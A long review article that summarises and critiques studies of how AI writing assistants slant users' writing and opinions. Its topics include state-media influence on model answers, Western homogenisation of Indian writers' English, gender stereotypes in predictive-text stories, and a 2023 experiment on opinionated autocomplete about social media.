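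Waight and colleagues combine the six studies in an inference to the best explanation. The experiment shows that training on state-media text can change a model's answers, but it used a small model and an unrealistic dose of that text. The audits cover models that people use, though they can't isolate a cause. Corpus matching and memorisation link the experiment to the audits by showing that commercial models were probably trained on the same kind of text that shifted Llama's answers. The researchers accept that each result has other possible explanations, some more benign, but argue that state control of the media fits all six best.

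That argument is convincing for China, where the researchers tested every step. It is weaker for the other 37 countries, for which they compared only the final answers. They did not, for example, search a Vietnamese corpus for scripted news or train a model on Turkmen newspapers.

### The same audits on newer models

The original audits ran between November 2023 and February 2025, and the companies had essentially retired the models by the time the paper appeared in May 2026. The researchers therefore repeated their analyses with newer models, as they explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The relationship with press freedom also appeared in GPT-5.5.

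Messing (2026), one of the paper's authors, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude scored 94% on the company's own test of political even-handedness, but a model could do well on such a test in one language and still answer differently in another.

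The newer models also completed far more of the memorised phrases, which Messing had expected because these models are larger. However, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the researchers allowed the newer models 256 tokens per answer instead of 64 and changed how they asked for a continuation. Some of the increase could come from these changes.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China of nine models in both languages. It used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy" in English. Its developer is subject to Chinese regulation, so the model's answers may reflect direct control as well as training text. The researchers think the influence on the American models was probably unintentional. They found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to shape the output of AI models, but they expect governments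 to try in future.

### Drafting text in an affected language

The six studies analysed models' answers, mainly to political questions. None tested a writing tool or measured whether users' attitudes changed. But people do use chatbots to write about these subjects. In a sample of 98 Chinese-language WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, 46 began with a request to generate text, often for school or work. Another 18 began with a request for proofreading, translation or a summary, and 29 with a question.

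It is therefore reasonable to infer, though untested, that asking in Chinese for an essay on China's parliament will tend to produce a more favourable draft than asking in English. The audits can't show how much more favourable, because the judges only chose between two answers. A win rate of 84% could reflect large differences or many slight ones.

Autocomplete might reproduce the official wording itself. The memorisation test was close to an autocomplete task, since the model was given half a sentence and supplied the rest. When a writer types the start of a common official phrase, the tool may suggest the official ending, even if the writer meant to finish the sentence differently. The effect of AI rewriting is harder to predict, because the writer's own text already gives the model a stance to follow.

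The writer would have little reason to suspect a state source. "Large language models separate the message from the messenger," says Brandon Stewart, a co-author of the paper, in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026). Someone who reads a party newspaper knows who published it and can discount what it says, but a suggested paragraph doesn't show where its content came from. This matters less for a student assigned to explain party doctrine, who may want the official language.

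The problem extends beyond propaganda. In a smaller test, Waight and colleagues asked three models in 56 languages when children should receive particular vaccine doses. When a country's official timing differed from the American timing, the models still gave the American timing between 51% and 69% of the time. A clinic that used such a model to draft a leaflet for parents could mistakenly print another country's schedule.

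A bilingual writer can look for a slant by requesting the same draft in two languages. If the drafts conflict, at least one is slanted or wrong, but the writer can't tell which from the comparison alone. Someone who writes in only one language can't easily make this check.

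## Western writing habits in suggestions given to Indian writers

Indians and Americans who write in English may get suggestions from the same AI model. Earlier audits found that such models favour Western, especially American, norms. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) tested whether AI suggestions carry this bias into Indians' writing.

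Nobody instructed the model to favour any culture, so its bias was learned. Unlike the audits of political opinion, the experiment traced that bias from an ordinary commercial model into what users wrote.

### Four short writing tasks

The researchers recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All had lived in one country their whole lives. The researchers randomly assigned 36 Indians and 29 Americans to write with suggestions, and the other 24 Indians and 29 Americans to write without them.

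Each participant wrote at least 50 words in English on each of four topics: a favourite food, a favourite celebrity or public figure, a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The topics follow the psychologist Geert Hofstede's model of culture as an onion. Food, heroes and festivals belong to the outer layers, which outsiders can observe, and values form the core. The email was meant to bring out values indirectly, through how people address a superior.

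When a writer paused, GPT-4o offered a continuation of up to ten words in grey. The writer could press Tab to accept it or keep typing to dismiss it. The model's instructions contained only the topic and some rules about format. In a trial, the researchers had added the line "Give American suggestions", but it made little difference. With or without it, the model offered Western suggestions by default and switched to Indian ones once the text mentioned something Indian.

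The first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

### Acceptance, corrections and time

| | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted in an average task | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from the model | 53% | 42% |
| Tasks in which the writer changed or deleted an accepted suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |
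| Average time per task without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per task with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35% | 30% |

Participants accepted 12.3% of all the suggestions they saw. The average acceptance rates per task are higher because people who ignore suggestions and keep typing see many more of them.

Both groups saved time, and the gap between 35% and 30% could easily be due to chance. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that Americans gained more. This claim is based on a different measure, for which the researchers divided each writer's speed by the number of suggestions accepted. Someone who accepts six suggestions must write twice as fast as someone who accepts three to get the same score. Indians accepted more suggestions, so they would tend to score lower even if each suggestion helped them just as much.

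The evidence on corrections is also weak. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the higher Indian figure as a sign that the suggestions suited Indians less well. But they tested the difference on 100 resampled versions of their data, and drawing enough resamples makes almost any difference significant with this method. With 144 Indian tasks and 116 American ones, chance alone could well produce a four-point gap. Indians had also accepted more text, so they had more that they might want to change.

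### How alike the essays became

To compare essays, the researchers turned each one into an embedding of 3,072 numbers that represents the whole text. They then calculated the cosine similarity of pairs of essays on the same topic by multiplying the two lists number by number, adding up the products and dividing by the vector lengths of both lists. Identical texts score 1. The short lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which both have a vector length of 1, have a similarity of 0.8.

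The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them, an effect size of 0.44. Essays also became more alike within each country. Some convergence is unsurprising when everyone gets help from the same model, and this convergence doesn't show that Indians moved towards Americans.

The researchers therefore looked at pairs in which only one writer had suggestions. Suggestions brought Indian essays closer to unaided American ones, with an effect size of 0.22, and American essays closer to unaided Indian ones by about half as much (0.12). This asymmetry is the best statistical evidence that the essays converged toward Western writing, but it is modest. The significance tests also treat every pair as a separate observation, although each essay appears in dozens of pairs, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

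A second test used a simple classifier trained to tell Indian essays from American ones. It was right 90.6% of the time for unaided essays and 83.5% for essays written with suggestions. For the leave-request emails alone, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time, so the suggestions removed most of the national difference that the classifier could detect in these emails. The emails don't mention festivals or dishes, so the change must lie in phrasing, tone or the reasons people gave for their absence.

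Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence. A grammar checker found significantly fewer errors in American essays written with suggestions, but the drop in Indian essays was not significant. Vocabulary did change. Without suggestions, Indians repeated words more than Americans did, and this difference disappeared with suggestions.

The control groups had no assistant, so some of the convergence may come from autocomplete in general. A third group, with suggestions from a model adapted to Indian English, would have helped separate that effect from the effect of the model's Western bias.

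### Diwali and biryani

The researchers also read the Indian participants' essays for changes that might not show up in the statistics. One person who wrote about Diwali without suggestions recalled, "I used to worship goddess Laxmi along with my family", and mentioned earthen lamps and the worship of cows. Another, who had suggestions, called the festival "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations". The second essay is accurate and mentions lamps and fireworks, but much of it could equally describe Christmas.

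An essay on biryani written without AI suggestions named a regional style (Malabar), an unusual ingredient (nutmeg) and the usual side dishes, while one written with suggestions praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". Agarwal and colleagues argue that such words exoticise Indian food, so that Indians describe their own cooking as an outsider would.

The essays being compared were written by different people, and the researchers give examples of the change but don't count how often it occurs. Some examples even show the opposite. In a pair about Pongal, a harvest festival, the essay written with suggestions explains that people honour the sun god, while the one written without them never explains what the festival is for.

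There is little evidence that suggestions changed which foods, festivals or people participants chose. Three Indian participants wrote about sushi with suggestions, and none did without them. Almost the same share chose Christmas in both groups (3 of 24 without suggestions, 5 of 36 with them). The paper reports that the share who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54% without suggestions to 44% with them. However, according to the list of names in its appendix, 23 of the 36 participants with suggestions chose an Indian, which would be a rise to 64%. The 44% seems to come from counting the 16 different Indian names instead of the 23 people who chose them.

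No Indian participant ended up writing about the first celebrity the model suggested. People evidently notice when a suggestion names the wrong person, but they may be less alert to a suggested adjective or cheerful closing sentence.

The experiment did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. Participants completed a questionnaire about their values after writing, but the researchers used it to check that the Indians and Americans differed, not to look for an effect of the suggestions. They warn that such tools could make people feel their own culture is inferior, but this is a hypothesis.

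### A repeat, and a test in Japanese

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted the experiment for 149 new participants, again with GPT-4o. Indians again relied more on the model, which supplied 44% of their text on average, compared with 18% for Americans. Every participant received suggestions, so the study can't confirm that suggestions make Indian essays more American.

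It instead tested a remedy, showing some participants a chart of the model's answers to 15 questions about values, such as how important religion and family are, before they wrote. The model supplied 24% of their text, compared with 36% for people who saw no chart, and their essays were less alike. The chart did not significantly reduce reliance on the model among participants who first answered the same questions themselves. Most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values on the chart, so the chart may have worked simply by reminding people that the model has a slant.

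Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, used newer models and whole drafts. They asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to each write three emails to a boss in their own language. Participants wrote the first alone, and for the other two they could edit a direct draft and an indirect, apologetic one. When writing alone, Japanese participants used more apologies, polite request forms and similar markers per 100 words than Americans did.

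The indirect draft added 4.9 markers per 100 words to the Americans' emails, and the direct draft removed 3.7 from the Japanese participants' emails. Drafts that matched the writers' usual style changed the count by only about 0.5 and 0.2. Sakai and colleagues conclude that a draft has more influence when it clashes with the writer's culture. But the same result could arise because participants kept most of the draft. On average, 87% to 95% of the final email came from the draft, so nearly everyone ended up with its style, and the people whose usual style differed most from it changed the most.

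The researchers deliberately picked the most contrasting of the 54 drafts that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had written, so their test didn't measure learned bias alone. Across the full set, which shows more about the models' defaults, drafts contained 10.5 markers per 100 words when the request was in Japanese and 7.8 when it was in English, so the models partly adapted to the language. An Indian who writes in English doesn't give the model this signal.

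### Less variety in polished text

Suggestions that make Indians and Americans write alike are one form of homogenisation. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) warn in their review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, that language models could standardise reasoning as well as language. In a later study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, Zhivar Sourati and other colleagues measured the effect on language.

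According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study, the researchers analysed more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles, academic papers and political speeches. They also had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of human-written texts, which reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%.

Variation can fall without the texts becoming simpler on average, for example if plain texts become more elaborate and elaborate ones plainer. The rewrites mostly kept the original meaning, since 87% scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning. A rewrite with a high score could still change what a text argues or how readers see its author.

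Rewriting also weakened some of the clues that word choice gives about the writer. Programs that infer personal characteristics from text were on average six percentage points less accurate on the rewritten versions. Pronoun use became a weaker clue to extraversion, words about friends became a weaker clue to loyalty, and words about the future became a weaker clue to age. Negative-emotion words still indicated neuroticism, religious words still indicated a concern with purity, and social words still indicated gender. A psychologist who assesses patients through their writing would lose information, but a job applicant might be glad to reveal less. All three models are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current tools.

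Traces of researchers' native languages in their English writing began to fade before ChatGPT. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained classifiers to infer researchers' native languages from their English abstracts, choosing among American English, British English and six other languages. One classifier was right for 73% of papers from 2015 or earlier, 65% of those from 2016 to 2022 and 63% of those from 2023 to 2025. Only the first fall is statistically significant, and it coincides with the spread of better machine translation.

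Direct rewriting had a much larger effect. After GPT-4o rewrote the oldest abstracts, the share of British ones that the classifier identified as British fell from 56% to 11%, while the share of American ones identified as American rose from 70% to 77%. Utami and Sasano take this as a sign that AI tools push text towards American English, in which case native speakers from Britain are affected too. Alternatively, the classifier may tend to label text "American" when it finds no other clue. The test had only 50 abstracts per variety in each period, and the researchers estimated native languages from authors' names and institutions.

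### When standard English helps

Some writers want their English to sound less foreign. Reviewers may judge a paper by its language as well as its content, which would give researchers who grew up with English an advantage. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) examined more than two million biomedical papers and found that AI-written content rose more in countries with lower English proficiency. This is evidence that researchers in those countries want help from AI, but it doesn't show that they benefit from it.

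*Bridging Language Barriers* (Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell, 2025) classified more than a million authors as native or non-native speakers of English and found that language models had made the two groups' vocabularies more similar in variety. Dalaman and colleagues think this could reduce non-native speakers' disadvantage. *Generative AI as a Linguistic Equalizer in Global Science* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues, 2025) studied 5.65 million articles from 2021 to 2024 and also found convergence. There was none before 2022, according to Science|Business' *A study suggests AI is helping non-native English speakers write better papers*. Utami and Sasano found that it began earlier, perhaps because they tested papers in computational linguistics, a field that adopts language tools early.

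The Indians' vocabulary also became as varied as the Americans', the kind of change that Dalaman and colleagues see as a possible benefit and Agarwal and colleagues see as a harm. Measuring similarity can't show which view is right. To show a benefit, researchers would need evidence that, for example, reviewers accept more papers or readers understand them better. The clearest benefit in the Indian experiment was speed, as the suggestions didn't significantly reduce grammatical errors.

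AI writing tools can remove signs of respect along with mistakes. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) had five small open models rewrite texts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" became "Please complete the task & respond promptly". An American reader may find the second version clearer, but it loses "kindly", which expresses respect for a superior in Indian English.

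When the researchers asked for more professional and grammatical text, the models removed 71.5% of politeness markers, compared with 37.1% of distinctive vocabulary. Asking for "professional" text may itself have led to these changes. The paper reports conflicting overall erasure rates, 10% and 53%, probably because the lower figure includes texts that had no markers to remove.

Improving clarity doesn't always require removing regional style. When Navneet and colleagues asked the models to improve clarity and grammar while preserving regional expressions, average erasure fell by 29% and the rewrites stayed slightly closer to the original meaning. But the expressions didn't always keep their function. Some rewrites kept "kindly" but used it as a general courtesy, without the deference it has in Indian English.

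## Gender stereotypes in predictive text

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018), in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, tested whether a slant in predictive text changes the tone of restaurant reviews. They trained a simple statistical model on Yelp reviews, which average 3.6 stars out of 5. To remove this positive bias, they gave the model equal numbers of reviews with each star rating, but its phrases still leaned positive. Crowd workers compared the model's phrases for the start of a sentence with the reviewers' own words, and rated the model's more positive in 164 of 263 cases, possibly because even angry reviews contain friendly phrases, such as a mention of the friend who recommended the place.

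The model had learned that lean from its training data. For their experiment with writers, Arnold and colleagues induced a stronger one by making the model more likely to generate positive phrases in one condition and negative phrases in the other. They adjusted the probabilities rather than forcing either kind of phrase, because a complaint in the middle of a glowing sentence would look like a mistake. Participants' reviews were more positive with the positive skew than with the negative one.

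When Arnold and colleagues repeated their test of the model's learned bias with single words instead of phrases, they found no clear difference in tone. But a single word can determine whether a doctor is a man or a woman, and most writers already have a default gender in mind.

### Seven stories on a phone

Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, analysed short stories by 414 people. Each participant continued seven story openings on a smartphone, using a keyboard the researchers had built. The keyboard offered 340 of the participants up to three possible next words as they wrote, and the other 74 wrote without predictions.

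| Scenario | Opening | What the predictions steered |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that" | The doctor's gender and confidence |
| President | "In the first 100 days, the new president was determined to focus" | The president's gender, and whether they are benevolent or threatening |
| Detective | Detective John Wilson has a partner he can (or can't) trust | The partner's gender |
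| Wedding | Joe (or Sherry) is happy to be marrying someone | The other partner's gender |
| Student | Abby (or John) joins a project group | Competitive or unassertive |
| Teacher | Mr (or Mrs) Brown taught at the narrator's school | Likable or repellent |
| Town hall | Rebecca (or Thomas) speaks about affordable housing | Liberal or conservative |

The predictions came from Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model. Its hidden prompt contained instructions, such as to suggest that the doctor is a woman, and two or three sample continuations. The prompt therefore induced the bias, which stayed in the same direction within each story but varied at random between stories so that participants would be less likely to guess the study's purpose.

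To classify the stories, the researchers gave each finished text to a larger model, Llama 3 70B, along with a statement to check, such as that the doctor is a woman, uses she/her pronouns or has a traditionally feminine name. They counted the statement as true if the model gave it a probability above 0.8. Many stories don't indicate the character's gender, so the shares of men and women may not add up to 100%.

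The researchers also ran the check word by word. In "The doctor said that she", the probability that the doctor is female jumps at "she", so that word is marked as defining the doctor's gender. They did the same for predictions that writers ignored, which let them compare how often people accepted gender-defining words. Ten graduate students checked 560 of the story codings, and their agreement with the model was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

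### Presidents and doctors

The percentages below follow from the ratios and significance tests that Baumler and Daumé report.

| Character in the story | No predictions | Stereotypical predictions | Counter-stereotypical predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| President, man | 59% | 59% | 35% |
| President, woman | 4% | 2% | 15% |
| President, gender not stated | 36% | 40% | 50% |
| Doctor, man | 26% | 43% | 25% |
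| Doctor, woman | 4% | 6% | 20% |
| Doctor, gender not stated | 70% | 52% | 55% |

When the model suggested a female president, writers made significantly fewer presidents male (effect size 0.50), but the increase in female presidents was just short of statistical significance. Male presidents still outnumbered female ones by 2.4 to 1. The model was instructed to suggest only women, so writers presumably typed nearly all of the male presidents themselves.

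In the doctor stories, by contrast, predictions of a female doctor raised the share with a female doctor from 4% to 20% (an effect size of 0.45) but left the share with a male doctor almost unchanged. The increase seems to have come mainly from stories that would otherwise have left the doctor's gender unspecified.

The pattern was similar in the other scenarios where writers chose a character's gender. Male detectives outnumbered female ones by 6.4 to 1 without predictions and by 1.4 to 1 with counter-stereotypical predictions. Without predictions, Joe married a woman 12 times as often as he married a man, but only 3 times as often when the model suggested a man. For Sherry, the ratio of husbands to wives fell from 5.7 to 1.4. The stereotypical version remained more common in all of these scenarios, though for doctors and for Sherry the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

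Stereotypical predictions had no significant effect on gender in any scenario, possibly because writers already share the usual stereotypes. This does not establish that such predictions do no harm, because the control group was small and the rise in male doctors from 26% to 43% narrowly missed significance. Some of the large ratios also rest on very few cases. Male presidents outnumbered female ones by 15 to 1 without predictions and by 34 to 1 with stereotypical ones, but each group had only three female presidents.

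### Which words writers accepted

The median participant who saw predictions took about 45% of their words from the model. Participants were more selective about words that set a character's gender, and accepted these significantly less often when they would make the character a woman. The effect size was 0.48 for detectives, 0.44 for presidents and 0.18 for doctors. In the president scenario, writers used the model's words equally often overall whichever gender it suggested, so they apparently accepted its other words while replacing "she" with "he".

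Baumler and Daumé suggest that stereotypes are harder to shift than opinions on topics such as social media, where earlier experiments moved people's writing in both directions. Another possible explanation is that writers were picturing the world as it is. Someone who imagines a president may think of an actual one, and most have been men. The experiment can't separate beliefs about what women are suited for from beliefs about how many women hold the job.

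Some evidence suggests that writers' beliefs about men's and women's competence affect whether they follow the model's suggestions. In a survey after the writing tasks, participants rated how competent their close friends would consider men and women, a question designed to get more honest answers than asking for their own views. When the model suggested a female detective, those who rated women higher wrote significantly more female detectives than those who rated men higher. The participant's own gender made no significant difference. People with only elementary English overrode the model least, so a biased keyboard may influence them more.

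### Weaker results for personality

Predictions about personality had less consistent effects, partly because writers mentioned the relevant trait in only 54% of stories on average, compared with 70% for gender.

Only 22 of 412 stories had a threatening president, including 8 of the 162 written with predictions of one. When the model suggested a threatening woman, participants often accepted the woman but made her benevolent. Similarly, predictions of an unconfident male doctor led to more male doctors but no significant rise in unconfident ones. Teachers were more often likable than repellent, whatever the model suggested.

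Some traits were also exceptions to the rule that stereotypes stay in the majority. When the model suggested that Abby was competitive, writers made her competitive far more often than unassertive, and when it suggested that Thomas was liberal, most of the Thomases with a clear political stance were liberal. The researchers counted these versions as counter-stereotypical because earlier surveys of Americans had linked competitiveness and conservatism with men. But even without predictions, Abby was competitive somewhat more often than unassertive, so the writers may not have held the stereotype that the experiment was meant to counter.

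In a side result, Thomas came across as more of a leader than Rebecca in the town hall stories written with predictions (effect size 0.42). The hidden instructions concerned political views and didn't mention leadership, so the difference may reflect a bias from Llama's training, from the writers or from both.

### Correcting the model alone

Baumler and Daumé call their counter-stereotypical condition an upper bound on what correcting the model can achieve. Companies are unlikely to release a keyboard whose suggestions always describe presidents as women. A more realistic correction would suggest men and women equally often and should have a smaller effect.

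They estimated how much smaller by drawing a straight line between the two extremes they had tested. If the model suggested female detectives half the time, about 25.5% of the detectives whose gender was clear would be women. If a developer wanted the stories to match the real proportion, which was 26.3% in the United States in 2023, the model would have to suggest women 52.2% of the time. Suggesting them 26.3% of the time would yield only 17.7% women in the finished stories.

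So users' stories can still be unbalanced even when the model is perfectly balanced. Correcting the model would still help, because only 13% of the detectives with a clear gender were women when writers had no predictions, and a balanced model would nearly double that share. This estimate assumes a straight-line relationship, however, and a real keyboard might show "he" and "she" side by side. Baumler and Daumé suspect that users would choose counter-stereotypical words even less often if a stereotypical alternative appeared next to them.

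The bound also applies only to this kind of tool and task. Longer suggestions might shift stories further. But participants were continuing a story someone else had begun and may have had no firm plan for it, which would make them easier to influence than someone texting a friend about a real doctor's appointment. The person texting already knows whether the doctor was a woman, though a keyboard's suggestions could still affect how they describe the doctor.

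### Suggesting praise for a job candidate

Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, tested counter-stereotypical suggestions that describe a person instead of choosing their gender. They asked 672 people to read closely matched résumés from "Jennifer" and "John", applicants for a financial analyst job, and then evaluate each in writing from memory. An autocomplete tool offered short phrases. Those for Jennifer stressed competence ("analytical and logical approach"), warmth ("warm and friendly") or neither, depending on the condition, while those for John were always neutral.

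With neutral or warm phrases, participants recommended a significantly lower salary for Jennifer than for John. With competence phrases, the gap largely disappeared, according to *Who Gets Hired, Paid, and Liked*, the University of Chicago's account of the study. Participants also rated Jennifer as more competent and were more likely to choose her to lead a difficult project. But they were less likely to say they would enjoy working with her. Liu and colleagues interpret this as backlash, the penalty women can face for behaving in ways people expect of men.

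This result is more encouraging for corrective suggestions than that of the story experiment, and it extends beyond the text to what people recommended. Phrases carry more content than single words, and people may accept a compliment about a candidate more easily than a change to a character they have already imagined.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the tool made people fairer. The tool suggested praise for one candidate's analytical ability but not for John's, and such praise could raise any candidate's salary. A condition with the same competence phrases for John would show how much of the gain came from countering a stereotype and how much from praise alone. An employer using such a tool would also have to decide which candidates it should praise before anyone had evaluated them.

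### Requests phrased in a style associated with women

A writing tool can also treat its users differently without suggesting anything about gender. In *It's How You Ask*, a Johns Hopkins University study, Van Koevering and Field (2026) examined whether the wording of a request affects the quality of the draft. They had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One used features that linguists have found more often in women's English: hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" instead of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other removed these features.

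Researchers gave hedged and direct versions of the requests to GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model, all of them old by late 2026. The hedged requests generally produced plainer text, with shorter words and a lower reading level, a tendency the models had learned. GPT-4's emails scored 60.2 for formality after hedged requests and 63.1 after direct ones.

The models may have been matching the user's tone. Van Koevering and Field argue against this because the complexity of a request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the reply, and usually much less. But replies vary mostly because people ask for different things, so the tone of the request could explain little of the total variation and still explain the whole gap between the two versions. GPT-4's emails differed far less in formality (about 3 points) than the requests did (15 points), so only a fraction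 of the difference carried over.

Some of the rewritten requests were artificial. One asked for help with a cover letter and included both "don't you think?" and "don't you agree?" Human raters gave the hedged versions 3.35 on a five-point scale of realism and the direct ones 4.33. Women who write to chatbots may hedge much less, and the study didn't compare replies to actual women and men.

It is also unclear whether plainer drafts harm anyone, since many colleagues would prefer a plain email. Van Koevering told *Human Resources Director* that an AI judge had favoured the drafts from direct requests "most of the time" (Dunham, 2026, *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*). The paper reports a weaker result. GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of drafts and rated the writer of the direct-request draft more competent in 25 cases, the other writer more competent in 11, and the two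 equal in 67. The other two answers were unusable.

Adding a typically male or female name for the sign-off barely changed the drafts. Names do affect other kinds of help. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), researchers asked models what salary a job candidate should request, with only a name to indicate gender. Every model recommended $1,594 to $15,915 more for men. A company that tested its tool only by swapping names in email requests would miss both problems.

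### Telling people that a sentence comes from AI

A warning might help writers resist biased suggestions when they can't rely on a corrected model. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple warning with 122 Spanish speakers. Participants rated their agreement with 20 gender-biased statements taken from Google's autocomplete, such as "Men suppress their feelings", and 20 accurate statements written by people, such as one about how few women hold positions of power. In one condition, participants learned that some statements were AI-generated, and in another they learned nothing about the source.

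The warning did not significantly change how much participants agreed with the autocomplete statements. The median rating was 3 out of 5 (neutral) with or without it. Participants also took no longer to judge these statements, although they spent about 0.3 seconds longer on the human-written ones. They agreed more with the human-written statements even without a warning, which may only mean that they recognised accurate claims.

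Serrano and colleagues conclude that AI authorship doesn't automatically make people doubt a statement. But their warning didn't identify which statements came from AI, so participants couldn't discount those in particular. A keyboard shows its suggestions in a separate bar, so the people who overrode "she" in the president stories knew which words were the model's, but they didn't know that someone had set the model to suggest a woman.

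## The 2023 experiment on essays about social media

The experiments on phone stories and job candidates recorded what people wrote and recommended, but not whether the suggestions changed their opinions on a public issue. This was still unknown in 2023, when Jakesch and colleagues tested it with GPT-3, then one of OpenAI's most capable models.

Their term for the effect, latent persuasion, builds on the idea of a nudge. A nudge makes one choice easier to take by changing how the choices are presented, as a pre-ticked box does. A writing assistant can similarly make one opinion easier to express than another. This can be harder to notice than a pre-ticked box, because users, policymakers and even the system's developers may not know which opinions a model is more likely to suggest.

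### A reply on a mock Reddit page

The researchers recruited 1,506 American adults through Prolific and showed them a page that imitated a Reddit discussion. Participants had to reply in at least five sentences to a post asking whether social media is good for society. The researchers wanted a topic with some political relevance on which few people have entrenched views. A control group of 507 people wrote without help, 508 had an assistant that argued social media is good for society, and 491 had one that argued it is bad.

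About 1.5 seconds after a participant stopped typing, a suggestion of at least two sentences began to appear letter by letter. The participant could accept it word by word with the Tab key, request another or keep typing.

In early trials, the hidden line at the start of the text was too weak. When writers argued strongly for the other side, the model's suggestions shifted to that side, because the model was continuing their sentences too. The researchers therefore inserted a second hidden instruction, just before the writer's latest sentence, to write one more sentence on the intended side.

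Human raters checked a sample of the suggestions. Of the suggestions that were complete sentences, 86% supported the intended side and 8% were balanced. When the model finished a sentence the participant had begun, 62% of its suggestions supported the intended side.

### Written opinions and survey answers

A separate group of 500 people labelled the opinion in each sentence of the posts. After writing, the participants answered a survey whose main question was whether social media is, overall, good for society.

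| | Critical assistant | No assistant | Favourable assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences arguing that social media is bad | 53% | 36% | 25% |
| Sentences arguing that social media is good | 18% | 28% | 45% |
| Survey: social media is not good for society | 41% | 33% | 25% |
| Survey: social media is good for society | 26% | 35% | 45% |

The paper reports that people with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side, but this is a ratio of odds. The odds that a sentence praised social media were 28 to 72 (0.39) in the control group and 45 to 55 (0.82) with the favourable assistant. The share of sentences praising social media rose from 28% to 45%, a factor of only 1.6.

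Each assistant shifted the opinion expressed in the posts by an effect size of about 0.5. The shifts in the survey were smaller, so people evidently wrote some things they didn't go on to endorse. The survey shifts were still statistically significant, at 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

The two assistants moved opinion in opposite directions, so merely having an assistant can't explain these shifts. When the two groups were compared directly, 45% of one and 26% of the other said that social media is good for society, an effect size of about 0.4.

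These shifts occurred even though participants did most of the writing. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text and accepted 11.5% whole. The remaining quarter mixed their words with the model's. About one participant in four accepted nothing, and one in ten took more than three-quarters of their post from the model. Participants accepted more text when the suggestions seemed to support their view than when the suggestions opposed it. Those in the opposed group wrote 72% of their sentences alone.

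The slant was present from the first sentence and didn't grow as the post went on. Control participants tended to open with two positive sentences, continue with two critical ones and end critically. Participants with an assistant kept roughly this pattern, but their posts were more positive or more critical throughout.

Few participants noticed that the assistant was one-sided. Among those whose views its suggestions supported, 80% agreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable" and 10% disagreed. Even among those whose views the suggestions opposed, 52% agreed and 30% disagreed. But the question combined balance with reasonableness, and a person could find a one-sided argument reasonable. Only 34% of participants whose views were supported, and 20% of those whose views were opposed, thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

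### Haste and the wish to please

Prolific pays people per task, so participants might have accepted whatever the assistant offered to finish sooner. If so, the effect should be concentrated among fast writers. To test this, Jakesch and colleagues scored each post from -1 (social media is bad) to 1 (social media is good). The average gap between an assistant group and the control group was 0.29. The gap was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes, which is ample time to write five sentences.

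Haste can therefore explain part of the effect on the posts, but not all of it. It may explain less than these numbers suggest, because accepting suggestions saves typing. Some people may have finished early because they used a lot of the model's text, rather than the reverse. This analysis covers only the posts. The survey is better evidence against haste, since someone who accepted sentences just to finish the task would have no reason to agree with them afterwards.

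Participants might also have guessed the purpose of the study and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers put other questions between the writing task and the main survey question to make this less likely. When they asked participants what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions.

Only 14% guessed the purpose, but the shift in the survey was also modest. If all of them gave the answer that matched the favourable assistant, and would otherwise have answered like the control group, the share who said that social media is good would rise from 35% to 44%, close to the 45% observed. The share who said it isn't good would fall from 33% to 28%, compared with the 25% observed. The wish to please could therefore explain most of the shift if everyone who guessed the purpose complied. It is unlikely that they all did, particularly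 as many participants didn't notice which side the assistant was on.

Neither check rules out that participants wanted to be consistent. Someone who has just posted that social media harms teenagers may feel awkward about praising it a few minutes later, even if they haven't guessed what the researchers were studying.

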